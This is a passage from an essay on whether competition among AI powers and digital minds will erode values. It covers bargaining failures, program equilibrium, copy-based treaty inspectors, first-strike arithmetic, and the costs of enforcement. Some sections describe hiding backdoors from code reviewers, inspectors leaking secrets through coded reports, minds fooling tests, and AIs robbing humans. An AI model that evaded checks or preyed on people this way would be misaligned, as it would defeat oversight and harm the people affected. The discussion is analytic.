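Assadi thinks three things could in principle stop competition from deciding a civilization's future. A world government could ban practices that nobody wants but that give an advantage. A civilization without a world government would need one of the other two. Independent powers could agree to hold back, which he calls strong multilateral coordination. Or defending territory could become so much easier than seizing it that each power could ignore its competitors, which he calls strong defensive advantage.

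If none of the three exists, he finds it hard to see how anyone could avoid an evolutionary future. This gives a lower bound on the chance of one:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi gives no figures. As an illustration, if the three chances are 70%, 60% and 50%, the bound is 21%. The true chance could be higher, because each condition makes choice possible but does not guarantee it.

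Dismissing the danger therefore requires high confidence in a world government, strong coordination or a defensive advantage. A person who gives even odds to a world government, and even odds to strong coordination without one, must be 96% sure of a defensive advantage to bring the bound down to 1%. Powers that fail to form a world government because they distrust one another will probably struggle to keep treaties too, so the chance that coordination fails should be higher for them than for powers in general.

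The bound assumes that civilization survives long enough for competition to shape it. A 20% chance that it does not would lower the bound from 21% to about 17%. The bound also does not estimate erosion. If half of all unchosen futures fell drastically short of what was possible, erosion would account for at least 8%.

### Why rivals fail to reach agreements

People sometimes manage a shared resource without any outside authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of fishing licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher moved to the next spot every day, so everybody had a turn at the best places, and the fishers watched one another for cheating. Assadi takes this case from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. He adds that countries have cooperated in a similar way to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

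Rivals with conflicting aims find this harder, even when they are rational and an agreement would benefit both. Another political scientist, James Fearon, explained why in work on the causes of war that Assadi draws on. One obstacle is hidden information. Suppose two powers dispute territory worth 100, and fighting would do 10 worth of damage to each. If both believe that the stronger has a 60% chance of winning, war is worth 50 to the stronger and 30 to the weaker. Any peaceful split that gives the stronger between 50 and 70 is better for both. But if each has secret weapons and believes its own chance of winning is 65%, each expects to gain 55 from war, and no split of 100 can give both that much.

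Rival AI powers could avoid war by revealing their weapons, but this might destroy the advantage that the weapons give. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi points out that the United States would win some trust by letting Russia put microphones in the Pentagon, but would also become much weaker. New techniques might let a power reveal only the facts that matter for bargaining. Cryptographers already have zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. Digital minds might also prove their resolve by opening part of their thoughts to a rival, though they would lose some privacy. Assadi warns that future technology might help deception more than openness.

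The other obstacle is that sovereign powers cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement. If the two rivals agree to divide the territory 60 to 40, the stronger will then have more resources, and nothing will stop it from demanding another 10 percent. Assadi told Hear This Idea that proposals for Ukraine to accept Russian control of Crimea in return for peace have the same problem, since Russia might invade again ten years later. Ukraine could not turn to a court to enforce the deal, as a company can when a supplier breaks a contract.

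Both sides could deposit money with a neutral party, which would keep the deposit of anyone who cheated. This works only if the deposit is worth more than the gain from cheating, so no deposit would deter a power that expected to gain the whole world. It also requires a neutral party that nobody can rob or bribe.

Rivals might instead build "treaty bots", machines designed to enforce an agreement automatically. Each side would worry that the other had tampered with the design. The Underhanded C Contest, which Assadi describes, shows how hard tampering can be to find. In 2015, contestants wrote software that was supposed to confirm that an object awaiting dismantling was a nuclear warhead. The code had to look correct to expert judges while secretly passing fakes, and the winner's program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material. A programming language that allows proofs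 about what a program does might have prevented this, but the two sides could still misread what they had proved.

### Programs that read each other

Some people expect AI systems to cooperate far better than humans because AI systems can show each other their code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) works out what this would make possible. In a one-time game between two players, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by betraying whatever the other does, so both betray and get 1.

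Now suppose that each player submits a program to choose its move, and each program can read the other's text. One possible program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and betrays otherwise. If both players submit it, both earn 3. If only one player submits it, it betrays the other player, who earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching programs. The players cooperate even though they will never meet again and no court can punish them.

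Tennenholtz proved more generally that programs that read each other's code in this way can sustain any outcome that gives every player at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it, which is 1 in this game. Some of these outcomes are very unfair. For example, one player could always cooperate while the other betrayed it 60% of the time, so that the first averaged 1.2 and the second 4.2. The exploited player would still do worse by refusing, because its earnings would then fall to 1.

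The identical-program method is also very fragile, because one extra space in the text or a different programming language would stop two programs from cooperating. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that simulate each other, so that they can respond to behaviour rather than exact text. Two such programs could go on simulating each other for ever. A simple fix is for each to cooperate outright 1% of the time, and otherwise to simulate the other and copy its move. The chain of simulations then ends after about 100 steps on average. A program that always betrayed would earn only 1.04 against this one, less than it would earn by cooperating.

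*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* applies the same idea to hidden information, using programs that determine what to reveal as well as how to act. In the territorial dispute, for example, each power's program could disclose that power's secret weapons only if the other's program would do the same and accept a split based on what both reveal.

These results assume that a player does what its program selects. Two AI powers would have to prove that the programs they displayed really controlled their armies, which would again require inspection. Even honest systems might struggle to explain themselves. Assadi thinks that if future AI is like a much larger version of today's machine-learning systems, its code may be no more transparent to it than our brains are to us. He still considers AIs more likely than humans to make commitments that others can check, because nobody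 yet knows what AI minds will be like, but he is not convinced that they will do it almost perfectly.

AI powers could also merge their goals. Two systems holding 60% and 40% of some territory might build a joint successor that weighted their goals 60/40, then shut themselves down. No separate party would remain to break the agreement. Each would first have to make sure the other had not hidden something in the successor, as the contestants did in the warhead program. Millidge thinks a mind formed by merging would probably have less arbitrary values than a single designed AI, since it would have to offer something to every mind that joined. But a weak mind could demand little, and repeated mergers might end in a singleton.

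### Loyal copies as inspectors

Rulers have always had to rely on people with aims of their own. Millidge gives the example of a pharaoh whose general may decide to become pharaoh, or whose officials may keep the taxes. An AI could give these jobs to copies of itself instead.

Copied human minds might do something similar. Shulman imagines groups that test a mind's loyalty in many staged situations and save a copy. As in the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, fresh copies would regularly replace those that had been working. The old copies would have to accept deletion, and some people already hold views that could make this easier. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers thought, or leaned towards thinking, that a person would survive the destruction of their body if a machine built an exact copy elsewhere.

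Rival powers, each run by a different group of copies, could use copies as inspectors to enforce a treaty. Each inspection team would include copies from both sides, working inside a program whose code everyone could read. They would all check the same incoming data, and any one could raise the alarm. Their messages would be short and public, so nobody could hide a code in them. The powers would also repeatedly reset the inspectors to their saved states. A power could then let the team look anywhere without fearing that a rival would learn its military secrets.

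In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that such groups would grow to the size of a civilization. People in a team or firm often share values closely, but people in a nation do so much less. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge back into one mind, so a group that always restarts from the same mind gives up much of what its members learn. Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the gains with fewer drawbacks. His objection about learning matters less for inspectors, who mainly need to be trustworthy. But somebody would still have to brief them on each new way of cheating, and could mislead them as easily as any fresh copy.

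### When a first strike pays

Inspection can reveal a betrayal, but the powers still need a reason not to betray one another. Millidge's conditions for cooperation include roughly equal power, repeated dealings, good communication and gains from trade. AI systems might communicate and remember better than people, because they could pass their thoughts directly to one another and need not forget a betrayal.

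Millidge is less confident about the other conditions. AI systems with very narrow goals might have less to trade, and the gaps in power between them might become very large. He distinguishes between an agent that is more powerful than any other and one that is more powerful than all the others together. Suppose one of five powers holds 30% of all resources and the others hold 17.5% each. The largest can beat any single rival, but any two rivals together hold more than it does. If it held 45% and the others 13.75% each, all four would have to unite against it, and it could prevent that by bribing only one.

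To see what repeated dealings contribute, suppose two powers play the earlier game round after round, and each values next round's earnings at 90% of this round's. Cooperating for ever is worth

3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30

If one power betrays the other and the victim never cooperates again, the traitor earns 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + 0.9 × 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 14

Betrayal does not pay if punishment is certain. But suppose that the betrayal is a surprise attack that eliminates the victim with probability q, after which the attacker earns 5 in every round, a total of 50. If the attack fails, the attacker gets the 14 it would have received from an ordinary betrayal. Cooperation holds only if

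q × 50 + (1 − q) × 14 ≤ 30

so q can be at most 16/36, or about 44%.

Longer horizons help surprisingly little. If d is the value of next round's earnings relative to this round's, the limit on q is

1 − 1/(2d)

Even if the powers cared almost equally about every future round, the limit would rise only to 50%, because a patient attacker also gives more weight to the later rewards of winning. With a harsher punishment, in which the victim of a failed attack could destroy the attacker and leave it with nothing after the first round, the limit would be about 56%.

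Powers can also lower q by keeping copies of themselves at several sites. If a civilization keeps a complete copy at each of eight sites, and each site has an independent 90% chance of being destroyed in an attack, the chance of losing all eight is 43%. That is just low enough to deter the attacker in the original example, provided that one surviving site can rebuild and retaliate and that the sites share no weakness.

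Inspectors do not need to be perfect to deter secret cheating, such as building banned weapons. Suppose a cheater earns 5 per round until caught and 1 per round afterward. Honesty then earns more if inspectors have at least an 11% chance of catching the cheater each round.

Loyal copies complicate this because they weaken the threat of retaliation. Shulman considers a power that could completely destroy its rival with a first strike but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. People who care about their own lives would see this as a catastrophe, but for a group of copies that treat deletion as routine, it might be no worse than an ordinary day's replacements. After building new hardware with what it captured, the group could restore its numbers in fewer than four doublings. The minds best suited to be inspectors could therefore also be very hard to deter.

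Prosperity may make people less willing to fight. Two people with $1,000 each might be tempted to fight for the other's money, but two billionaires have little to gain and a lot to lose. Assadi, who takes this argument from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, adds that it depends on modern human psychology, which could change. A mind that valued its second billion as much as its first would accept a gamble with a 60% chance of doubling its wealth and a 40% chance of losing everything, because on average it would end up 20% richer.

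### Territory that others cannot take

A power with strong defences would not have to rely on its rivals' promises. Assadi told Hear This Idea that a power has this kind of protection if it can keep its resources without great limits on how it uses them. His example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farming spread across the major continents, but the islands' foragers could live as they liked until ships could reach them.

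A large but finite defensive advantage might only delay defeat. In the earlier example, the taxed bloc's wealth grew by 3.5% a year and its rival's by 4%. Suppose that defence costs a hundredth as much as attack, and that the bloc spends a tenth of its wealth on defence. If the two start equal, the bloc is safe for about 460 years, until its rival is ten times richer. Spending everything on defence would keep it safe for about 920 years, but would leave nothing for the life it was trying to protect. In an economy that doubled every month, the 460 years would shrink to about 27 months. Defence can protect a slower-growing power indefinitely only if its advantage keeps up with the growing gap in wealth, or if growth ends before the rival becomes rich enough to overcome it.

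A bomb that could destroy the world could protect even a poor power. Assadi imagines that every country owns one and can therefore insist that others leave it alone. He mentions Lukas Finnveden's objection that it is strange to call such a weapon defensive. Relying on such bombs would also be dangerous. If 100 powers each had a 0.01% chance per year of setting one off, the world would have only about a 50% chance of lasting 69 years.

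Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish. In the same interview, the host cites the writer Gwern's argument that an attack in space might be hard to trace, which would favour whoever struck first. Assadi has no firm view on whether space favours attackers or defenders. In tens of billions of years, cosmic expansion will protect each group of galaxies from outsiders, but the powers within each group would still have to deal with one another.

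### Why peace is not enough

Values could erode even if nobody ever attacked anybody. On the Hear This Idea podcast, Assadi imagined a rule that bans violence and gives whoever reaches a star first permanent ownership of it. The people most determined to grab stars might still end up with most of them. Patient agents could keep up, but only if their aims didn't change as they competed.

Uneven growth can also destroy the balance of power that made peace possible. Suppose that, in the group of five where one power holds 30% of all resources, that power grows one percentage point a year faster than the others. After about 85 years it will hold half of all resources, and from then on the others could not match it even if they united. They would gradually lose the ability to enforce a treaty that banned war but did not limit growth.

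Newcomers pose a similar problem. A small group might leave one of the powers with 0.1% of the world's resources and refuse to sign anything. If its resources grew one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, it would own half of everything in about 690 years. The powers would therefore probably need to limit growth, and either bind new entrants to the same rules or keep them out. Alanya's fishers had both kinds of rules, limiting the number of boats and controlling where each could fish. Such rules can also protect insiders at the expense of others, and a treaty that kept out ruthless newcomers could keep out kinder ones too.

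The repeated game could also describe a treaty on growth, where cooperating means keeping to the agreed rate and betraying means secretly growing faster. Such a treaty would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, because a country can count its neighbour's missiles more easily than the copies of minds running inside its neighbour's computers. The powers would also have to stop ruthless minds from taking over within their own borders, perhaps with taxes like those Bostrom proposed. An alliance able to enforce all this would be close to a singleton.

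### Shared law without shared values

Hanson would ask for much less agreement. *Prefer Law To Values* compares choosing what kind of robots we want to choosing a country to move to. Most people would want to find friends, affordable goods and protection from theft and violence there, and few would choose based on a survey of its citizens' values. While AI systems are roughly as capable as people, Hanson would want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once they are vastly more capable, he thinks people will be more like retirees living on their savings, and will mainly need the AI systems to respect their property.

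He hopes that AI systems will keep peace among themselves using the same law they use with humans. Stealing from humans would then weaken a legal system that the AI systems themselves relied on. Suppose that humans own 1% of all wealth and AI systems own the rest, and that the AI systems would lose a fifth of their wealth if property law collapsed. Seizing everything humans own would be profitable only if the chance of causing a collapse was below about 5%. If humans owned only 0.01%, that threshold would be about 0.05%. Humans would thus be somewhat safer as their share of wealth shrank, because there would be less to steal.

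This protection disappears if the strong can rob the weak without endangering their own property. European settlers in North America took land from its inhabitants while keeping strict property law among themselves. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that robbery would seem worthwhile to a stronger creature if the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of anything its owner might produce with it. Very cheap and efficient AI systems could easily meet that condition, since they would make much better use of whatever they took.

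Readers of Hanson's post raised other objections. One pointed out that engineers who could make AI value obeying the law could presumably give it other good values too. Another asked what would happen if the AIs wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and argued that any such law would have to prevent power from becoming concentrated. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* agrees with Hanson that it hardly matters whether a stranger shares your tastes. But an AI that wanted you to have a good life would be far better for you than one that merely traded with you.

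Law without shared values does little to stop values from eroding, though it might protect people while that happens. Everyone could respect property rights and honor contracts while minds that cared only for growth came to own nearly everything. Hanson largely accepts this, since he expects humans to have a comfortable but not central place in such a world.

Hanson does suggest a way to preserve particular values under such a law. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, whose ideal was for AI systems to provably keep good values and pass them on to every system they create. Hanson thinks it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones to keep specific loyalties, through legally enforced contracts. A mind could then receive an income for as long as it kept caring about music, say, or its human ancestors.

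The payments would have to make up for the growth that loyal minds gave up. If caring about music slowed a mind's growth by half a percentage point a year, the fund would have to pay it about 0.5% of the mind's wealth every year. Bostrom wanted governments to make this kind of transfer. Like a guaranteed income for copies, a fixed fund would run out if loyal minds multiplied freely. Its trustees, like Bostrom's tax collectors, would also have to spot pretenders, and might be unable to do so without looking inside the minds they paid.

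## What freedoms would digital minds lose to enforcement?

To stop values from eroding, a world government or an alliance would have to inspect minds and also control how they multiply, how they change and where they go. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that freedom of reproduction, speech and thought would all need adapting for AI systems with superhuman abilities in those areas. They compare this to laws that limit what billionaires can spend on election campaigns.

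Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest telling fair restrictions from prejudiced ones by asking whether people would accept the same rule if they had the same powers. If anybody could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, people would probably limit births, so a similar limit on digital minds' reproduction need not be prejudice. But the test only detects double standards, and people might accept a rule that was bad for everyone.

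### Copying and voting

Limits on copying block the fastest way for values to erode, which is for minds that accept the worst terms to multiply until they outnumber the rest. Shulman and Bostrom mention a mild version that would require parents to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs. The bond would keep copies out of poverty, but the minds most devoted to growth could pay it most easily, so they could still come to dominate.

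Quotas on copying would slow the takeover but not stop it. If every mind could copy itself once a century, and 1% always did while the rest only kept their numbers steady, the descendants of that 1% would make up half the population after about 660 years. To prevent this, a government would have to let a lineage make a new copy only when it lost an old one. That is stricter than China's one-child policy, which lasted about 35 years and which few people elsewhere regard as a model.

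Copying also threatens elections. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that if anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either regulate the creation of such minds or modify the principle of one person, one vote. One option is to make a mind share its vote with its copies. If the mind and all its copies duplicated once a decade, each would hold less than a thousandth of a vote after a century, even if they had come to disagree about everything.

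Bostrom and Shulman also accept that the law might limit the political power of illegally copied minds to discourage illegal copying. The copies would then be penalised for what their maker did. Many countries once penalised children born outside marriage in a similar way, but have since abandoned the practice as unjust.

Large numbers of copies could also make strong moral claims on resources. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would be hard to justify giving that energy to the person. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom mix such claims, which depend on numbers, with the claims of single minds that get more well-being from each unit of resources. Enforcing a limit on copying prevents only the claims that depend on numbers.

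### Editing oneself

Restrictions on self-editing would stop minds from removing their own leisure, affection or consciousness in order to work better. Requiring informed consent would be milder but might not protect them enough. An edit can make a mind unwilling to reverse it, as Bostrom and Shulman point out, and employers, religious authorities or friends may press for it. Once rivals have edited themselves, a mind that refuses may lose its livelihood.

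The closest human comparison is sport, where athletes can welcome a ban on doping because it spares them a choice between their health and losing. But an athlete can leave the sport, whereas a rule on editing would apply to a mind's whole life. It would also forbid many beneficial edits. Bostrom and Shulman expect editing to help minds break addictions, keep promises, bear hardship and enjoy life more. Under a complete ban, a mind in constant misery would have no way to cure itself.

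A narrower ban could cover only edits that remove a mind's ability or wish to change back. That would preserve most of the benefits. However, inspectors would have to predict which edits would have that effect, and a mind's own forecast of its future wishes may be wrong.

### Creating minds with forbidden values

A ban on building locusts would prevent a threat that a truce can't, since a locust has no reason to sign one. Holding makers liable for the harm their creations do would be milder. But a locust could grow without breaking any law, and by the time it became dangerous, its maker could not recall it or pay for the damage.

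The ban seems more oppressive if a new mind is like a child than if it is like a product. Governments already forbid people to build certain weapons, but they do not inspect the values that parents pass on. Shulman and Bostrom observe that cultures routinely teach children to respect existing norms, but that instilling the same dispositions by genetic engineering would be more controversial. The designer of a digital mind has to choose some of its dispositions anyway, so banning a few of them takes away less freedom than it would from a human parent.

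The larger loss of freedom may come from mistakes. Suppose inspectors examine a million new designs, of which 100 are locusts, with a test that catches 99% of locusts and wrongly rejects 1% of harmless minds. They would catch 99 locusts and miss one, but they would also reject about 10,000 harmless minds, so about 99% of the minds they rejected would be harmless.

### Keeping thoughts private

Every other rule depends on inspection, because a mind could copy or edit itself without any outward sign. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to monitor even privately owned computers, since somebody could imprison, mistreat or murder a digital mind inside one without anyone noticing. An AI might also create conscious beings within its own thoughts and abuse them, which they call "mind crime", so they think protective rules may have to cover private thought.

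Police today usually need evidence before they search a house, and a similar rule for minds would be much less intrusive than searching them without evidence. The rule works for houses because outsiders can notice abuse when neighbours hear screams or children go to school, but a victim inside a computer has no neighbours to notice. Child-protection officers can enter a home, but no human society has ever been able to search what a parent is thinking, so people have never had to decide whether to allow it.

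Because encryption could make some things easier to hide, an enforcer might ban any program that inspectors cannot read. Minds with only innocent secrets would then lose their privacy too.

### Spreading ideas

Values can also become less common because rival values spread more easily. Digital minds would be unusually exposed to this. According to Bostrom and Shulman, someone could experiment on one copy of a mind until they found its psychological weaknesses, then exploit them in all the other copies. Rules against such manipulation would protect minds' values.

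Bostrom and Shulman suggest requiring people to use "guardian" AIs or special interfaces when they deal with very persuasive systems. This is milder than censorship, but a guardian that filters the arguments users see has a lot of influence over what they believe. If users can switch the guardian off, one of these systems may convince them to.

People already accept laws against fraud, rules on advertising and limits on campaign spending. Most of these restrict how people persuade others, not which conclusions they may argue for. A ban on promoting locust-like values would restrict the conclusions, and a government could stretch it to cover anyone who thought the rules on growth were too strict. It would be safer to ban particular methods of persuasion, such as using an argument rehearsed on unwilling copies of the listener.

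### Leaving for space

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson predicts that a strong world government would be tempted to ban settlement beyond some manageable distance. If the government had brought economic competition, population growth and value drift under control, independent colonies could abandon all those controls and then outcompete the home system. He adds that colonies would lower the status of officials at the centre, giving them a reason to keep the ban even if it protects nothing.

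One successful escape could undo everything else enforcement had achieved. If ten groups a year tried to leave in secret and patrols stopped 99.9% of them, one group would still get away every century on average. A commenter on Hanson's post notes that people escape even from North Korea, and asks what kind of tyranny could reduce the number to zero forever.

Licensing colonies instead of banning them would leave more freedom, but distance would make licences as hard to enforce as any other law. The alternative is Bostrom's plan to build obedience into settlers before they leave. They would keep their freedom to travel but lose some freedom to change.

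Humans accept limits on entering countries far more readily than limits on leaving them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to leave any country, and people generally regard states that stop their citizens from leaving as oppressive. A ban on settling space would also be a limit on leaving. It would be less severe while there was plenty of room at home and more severe as the home system filled up. It would also take away the last escape from a government that had turned bad.

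### Resetting a mind

Restoring a mind to an earlier state would be an enforcer's most powerful remedy. It could undo a harmful edit, remove a dangerous skill or turn a locust back into what it was before. It would also erase everything the mind had learned and every friendship it had formed since that state was saved.

Losing an hour of experience to a reset might be no worse than forgetting a dull evening, but digital minds may run much faster than people and could lose years. For a mind running at a thousand times human speed, a one-week review lasts about 19 subjective years. If the reviewers then ordered a reset, they would erase all of that experience.

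It is unclear whether a reset would cure the mind or kill it. Bostrom and Shulman think that a person could survive as an emulation, much as somebody survives a coma. By that standard, the earlier self survives a reset and wakes up later than it expected. The later self, with its 19 years, has no successor and may have more to lose than the earlier one.

A mind might agree to a safety pact and then, after its values change, beg its overseer not to enforce it, so its earlier consent does not settle whether enforcement is justified. Human law lets patients decide in advance how doctors should treat them once they can no longer decide for themselves, but it does not usually force a nun to stay in her convent because of a vow she took at twenty. A changed mind that can argue its case is more like the nun than the patient. But if the overseer always gave way to such arguments, the pact would be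 useless against the changes it exists to reverse.

An enforcer that resets a mind could store the later version instead of deleting it. Similarly, Bostrom and Shulman propose that society save the states of early AI systems it restricts for public safety, and compensate them once it has better ways to keep order. Storage takes few resources, and a mind that is not running feels nothing. But the promise to wake the mind would have to hold for as long as it was stored, and a government could keep calling the reset a pause without ever waking it.

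I worry about the political use of resets more as a practical temptation than as an abstract possibility, because a reset would remove both the critic and the reasons for the criticism.

Imprisonment may leave a person's hatred of the government intact, but resetting a digital citizen to last year's state would erase her memory of why she had turned against it.

### When the enforcer is the danger

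Bostrom fears that a civilization relying on prevention alone might have to ban individual experiments and enhancement, as well as social reorganisation, to stop harmful variants from ever arising. He calls the result a "fossilized world" and thinks it undesirable in itself, even if it worked.

Carlsmith compares overcautious rulers to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children after hearing a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A government that feared new kinds of mind might destroy them before they grew strong, including some that would have been better than their makers. He also warns that people tend to judge control by the version they like best, when the version they get may be totalitarian, or merely incompetent, stagnant and closed to newcomers.

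He told ForeCast that the people most pessimistic about competition would need a kind of "fractal totalitarianism" to end it, because selection can occur wherever there is variety. He is more moderate and thinks it might be enough to limit a few kinds of competition, such as violence, while allowing many others, as economies already do.

Caplan thinks enforcement could become the greater catastrophe. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) considers the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He put that chance at 5% (Econlib, 2008), though he admits the number involves guesswork. The estimate already allows for the possibility that no world government forms. If the chance of one forming were 20%, his estimate would imply a 25% chance that a world government, once formed, becomes a lasting tyranny.

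In extracts from a draft on Econlib (2005), Caplan explained why totalitarian regimes have not lasted. They need successors who still believe in the system. While freer countries exist, though, they must let future leaders learn from outsiders or fall behind. A world government would not face this dilemma, and neither would a regime run by an AI that never died, as Clare noted in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024).

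Caplan concludes that moderation and inaction are underrated, because many problems that once seemed intolerable were less bad than the attempts to solve them. This is good advice when a problem shrinks or stays the same size, but the effects of selection compound. In the earlier arithmetic, a ruthless type that began with a millionth of all resources needed about 1,380 years to reach half, which leaves plenty of time to wait and see. The same contest would take about five years in an economy that doubled every month.

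Fast change also weakens the idea that people would be free if nobody enforced anything. Bostrom and Shulman point out that wars, revolutions and seizures of property might keep happening at their historical rate, but measured in digital time. In a society running a thousand times faster, an upheaval that used to come once a century would come roughly every five weeks. They conclude that human security requires extremely stable peace.

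### Lowering the price

Taxes on ruthless kinds of mind could replace many bans. That would restore some choice but very little privacy, since tax collectors would still have to inspect minds.

Enforcement could also leave most minds free by restricting only the locusts that would crowd out eudaemonic agents. Bostrom thinks a singleton could also permit experiments, because it could still intervene if one turned out badly.

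Locusts grow slowly at first, which makes this more practical. Suppose inspectors use a test that almost never accuses a harmless mind but catches a locust only 10% of the time. If they repeat it every year, the chance that a locust escapes notice for a century is about 1 in 38,000, if the tests are independent. But a locust that had learned to fool the test would pass every time, and a very fast economy might not allow a century of tests.

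Partial locusts would make it hard to decide who counts as a locust, and Carlsmith told ForeCast that he would like bargains to include them wherever possible. A government with a broad definition of "locust" could use it against any ambitious minority.

Requiring consent before anyone copies a mind would at least stop people from pirating minds and holding the copies captive. It would do little to protect the copies made with consent, because the minds that accept the worst terms would be copied most. Bostrom and Shulman also oppose creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of being created, because a designer could have built in that approval. A consent rule therefore needs to be paired with a minimum standard of living.

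Inspectors can be less intrusive than human police. Bostrom and Shulman would have digital minds search private computers and report only whether they found a crime. Like the treaty inspectors, these minds would then forget what they had seen. A corrupt inspector could still leak secrets by using its reports as a code. With one yes-or-no answer a day, it would need 256 days to leak a typical 256-bit encryption key, and its false accusations would probably expose it first. Even if secrets stayed safe, this kind of inspection would not protect minds from a bad definition of crime.

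Separate communities could share a few common laws covering only minds that spread like locusts, growth, and the right to leave. One community might ban self-editing while its neighbour encouraged it, and a mind that disliked the rules could move. This arrangement would suit the nearly invisible kind of singleton that Bostrom described.

Minds that can travel as data could move easily, but their right to leave would be harder to guarantee. A community could let a dissident go but keep a copy of her, and the copy would still be a prisoner. The common law would have to forbid this, and its inspectors would have to search every community's computers for such copies. Even a law with very few rules could therefore require a great deal of surveillance.

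*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that Bostrom and Shulman are adapting the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world in which its basic assumptions will not hold. The dissident's copy illustrates this problem, because a right to leave assumes that a person is in one place at a time.

### At the mercy of a kind ruler

How much freedom remains under a benign enforcer depends on what freedom means. On one view, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, they are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. A slave whose kind master never gives orders is free on the first view but not on the second.

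Suppose a superintelligent machine enforces a few rules against locusts and intervenes once in a thousand years. Almost everybody is free if freedom means not being interfered with, but nobody is if it means not being subject to another's unchecked power, because the machine could reset any of them tomorrow and they could not stop it. The number of rules matters much less than whether the people under them can challenge a decision and replace whoever made it.

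The two views differ even more about minds designed to accept their restrictions. On the first view, a mind that never wants to copy itself or leave home loses nothing, because no inspector will ever have to stop it. On the second, its designer has exercised more power over it than any police force could. Shulman and Bostrom consider protecting humans by creating a large majority of happy digital minds that support the arrangement, and they ask whether shaping the minds' preferences this way would be objectionable even if the result were good.

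Republican freedom is compatible with some enforcement, because digital minds would also be at one another's mercy without it. Whoever owned the hardware could copy, alter or delete the minds running on it. An enforcer that prevented this would free them from many masters, but it would be a master itself unless somebody could hold it to account. One way to do that is to have several groups in society jointly supervise AI security forces, as Bostrom and Shulman want. But ruthless minds could try to capture any group that shared control.

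Suppose a benign enforcer has a 0.1% chance each year of becoming permanently oppressive. Someone who lives under it for 80 years has about an 8% chance of seeing that happen, but a mind that lives under it for 1,000 years has a 63% chance. The long-lived mind would therefore have a strong reason to want the power to remove the enforcer, even if it cared only about actual interference and not about the enforcer's power to interfere.

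An enforcer could instead be a machine that can only apply published rules. Nobody would be subject to its arbitrary decisions, so it would satisfy the republican view better than officials with wide discretion. Bostrom and Shulman note, however, that exact copies of minds committed to enforcing a law could support tyranny as reliably as they protect minority rights. If the rules turned out cruel, the machine would keep applying them, and even the people who wrote them could not stop it.

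## Should a civilization's values be kept from changing at all?

A machine that applied published rules forever would need rules that deserved to last that long. A civilization that wanted such permanence would have to decide which values to fix and which kinds of change to protect them from. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a society can be stable against some sources of change and open to others. For example, its laws might change only when its citizens vote. A civilization could therefore fix a full list of values, a few minimum guarantees, a procedure for changing its values, or nothing.

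### A full list of values

Fixing a full list of values forbids the most change. If a mind came to care less about something on the list, or began to care about something missing from it, the civilization would treat the change as a fault and undo it. The majority votes that protect stored minds from flipped bits would also undo good changes, because they overrule any copy that differs from the rest, even one that has noticed a mistake all the others share.

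People in the past would have preserved things that we now find appalling. The framers of the American constitution allowed almost all of it to be amended, but one of the few clauses they shielded from amendment, until 1808, protected the import of slaves. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes the crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 to eradicate Catharism, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 Cathars, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. With AI inspectors, later popes could have prevented any other heresy from ever taking its place.

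A list also has to be right about everything on it. If each of 100 entries had an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole list would have about a 0.6% chance of being right. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks we should act as if we had almost no idea what the best possible futures would look like, and that committing to one vision today would be a great mistake. Stein's summary of an earlier MacAskill book, titled *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, says that future people may disagree with us and will probably have more insight.

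It is also unclear how specific the entries should be. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a conversation about this between Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace. Someone who loves a song might accept losing it as long as people still liked hip hop, and accept losing hip hop as long as people still liked music. They might even give up music if people still enjoyed something complex and difficult that allowed for skill and expression. Hanson was bothered that he could find no principle for where to stop. Grace replied that people have a reason to preserve whatever they do value. Her answer is reasonable, but many people could not say which of these they value.

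A civilization's values could become almost entirely fixed even if no government required it. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die and newcomers with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, minds that never die and that choose their successors' preferences could stop it.

### A short floor

A short list of permanent rules might guarantee only that conscious lives worth living continue. It would forbid Bostrom's economy of unconscious modules and a world in which everyone was miserable, but leave nearly everything else open. Finnveden and colleagues see a case for enshrining some basic human rights, and add that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from ever being locked in. Groups with very different values might still agree that certain catastrophes should never happen.

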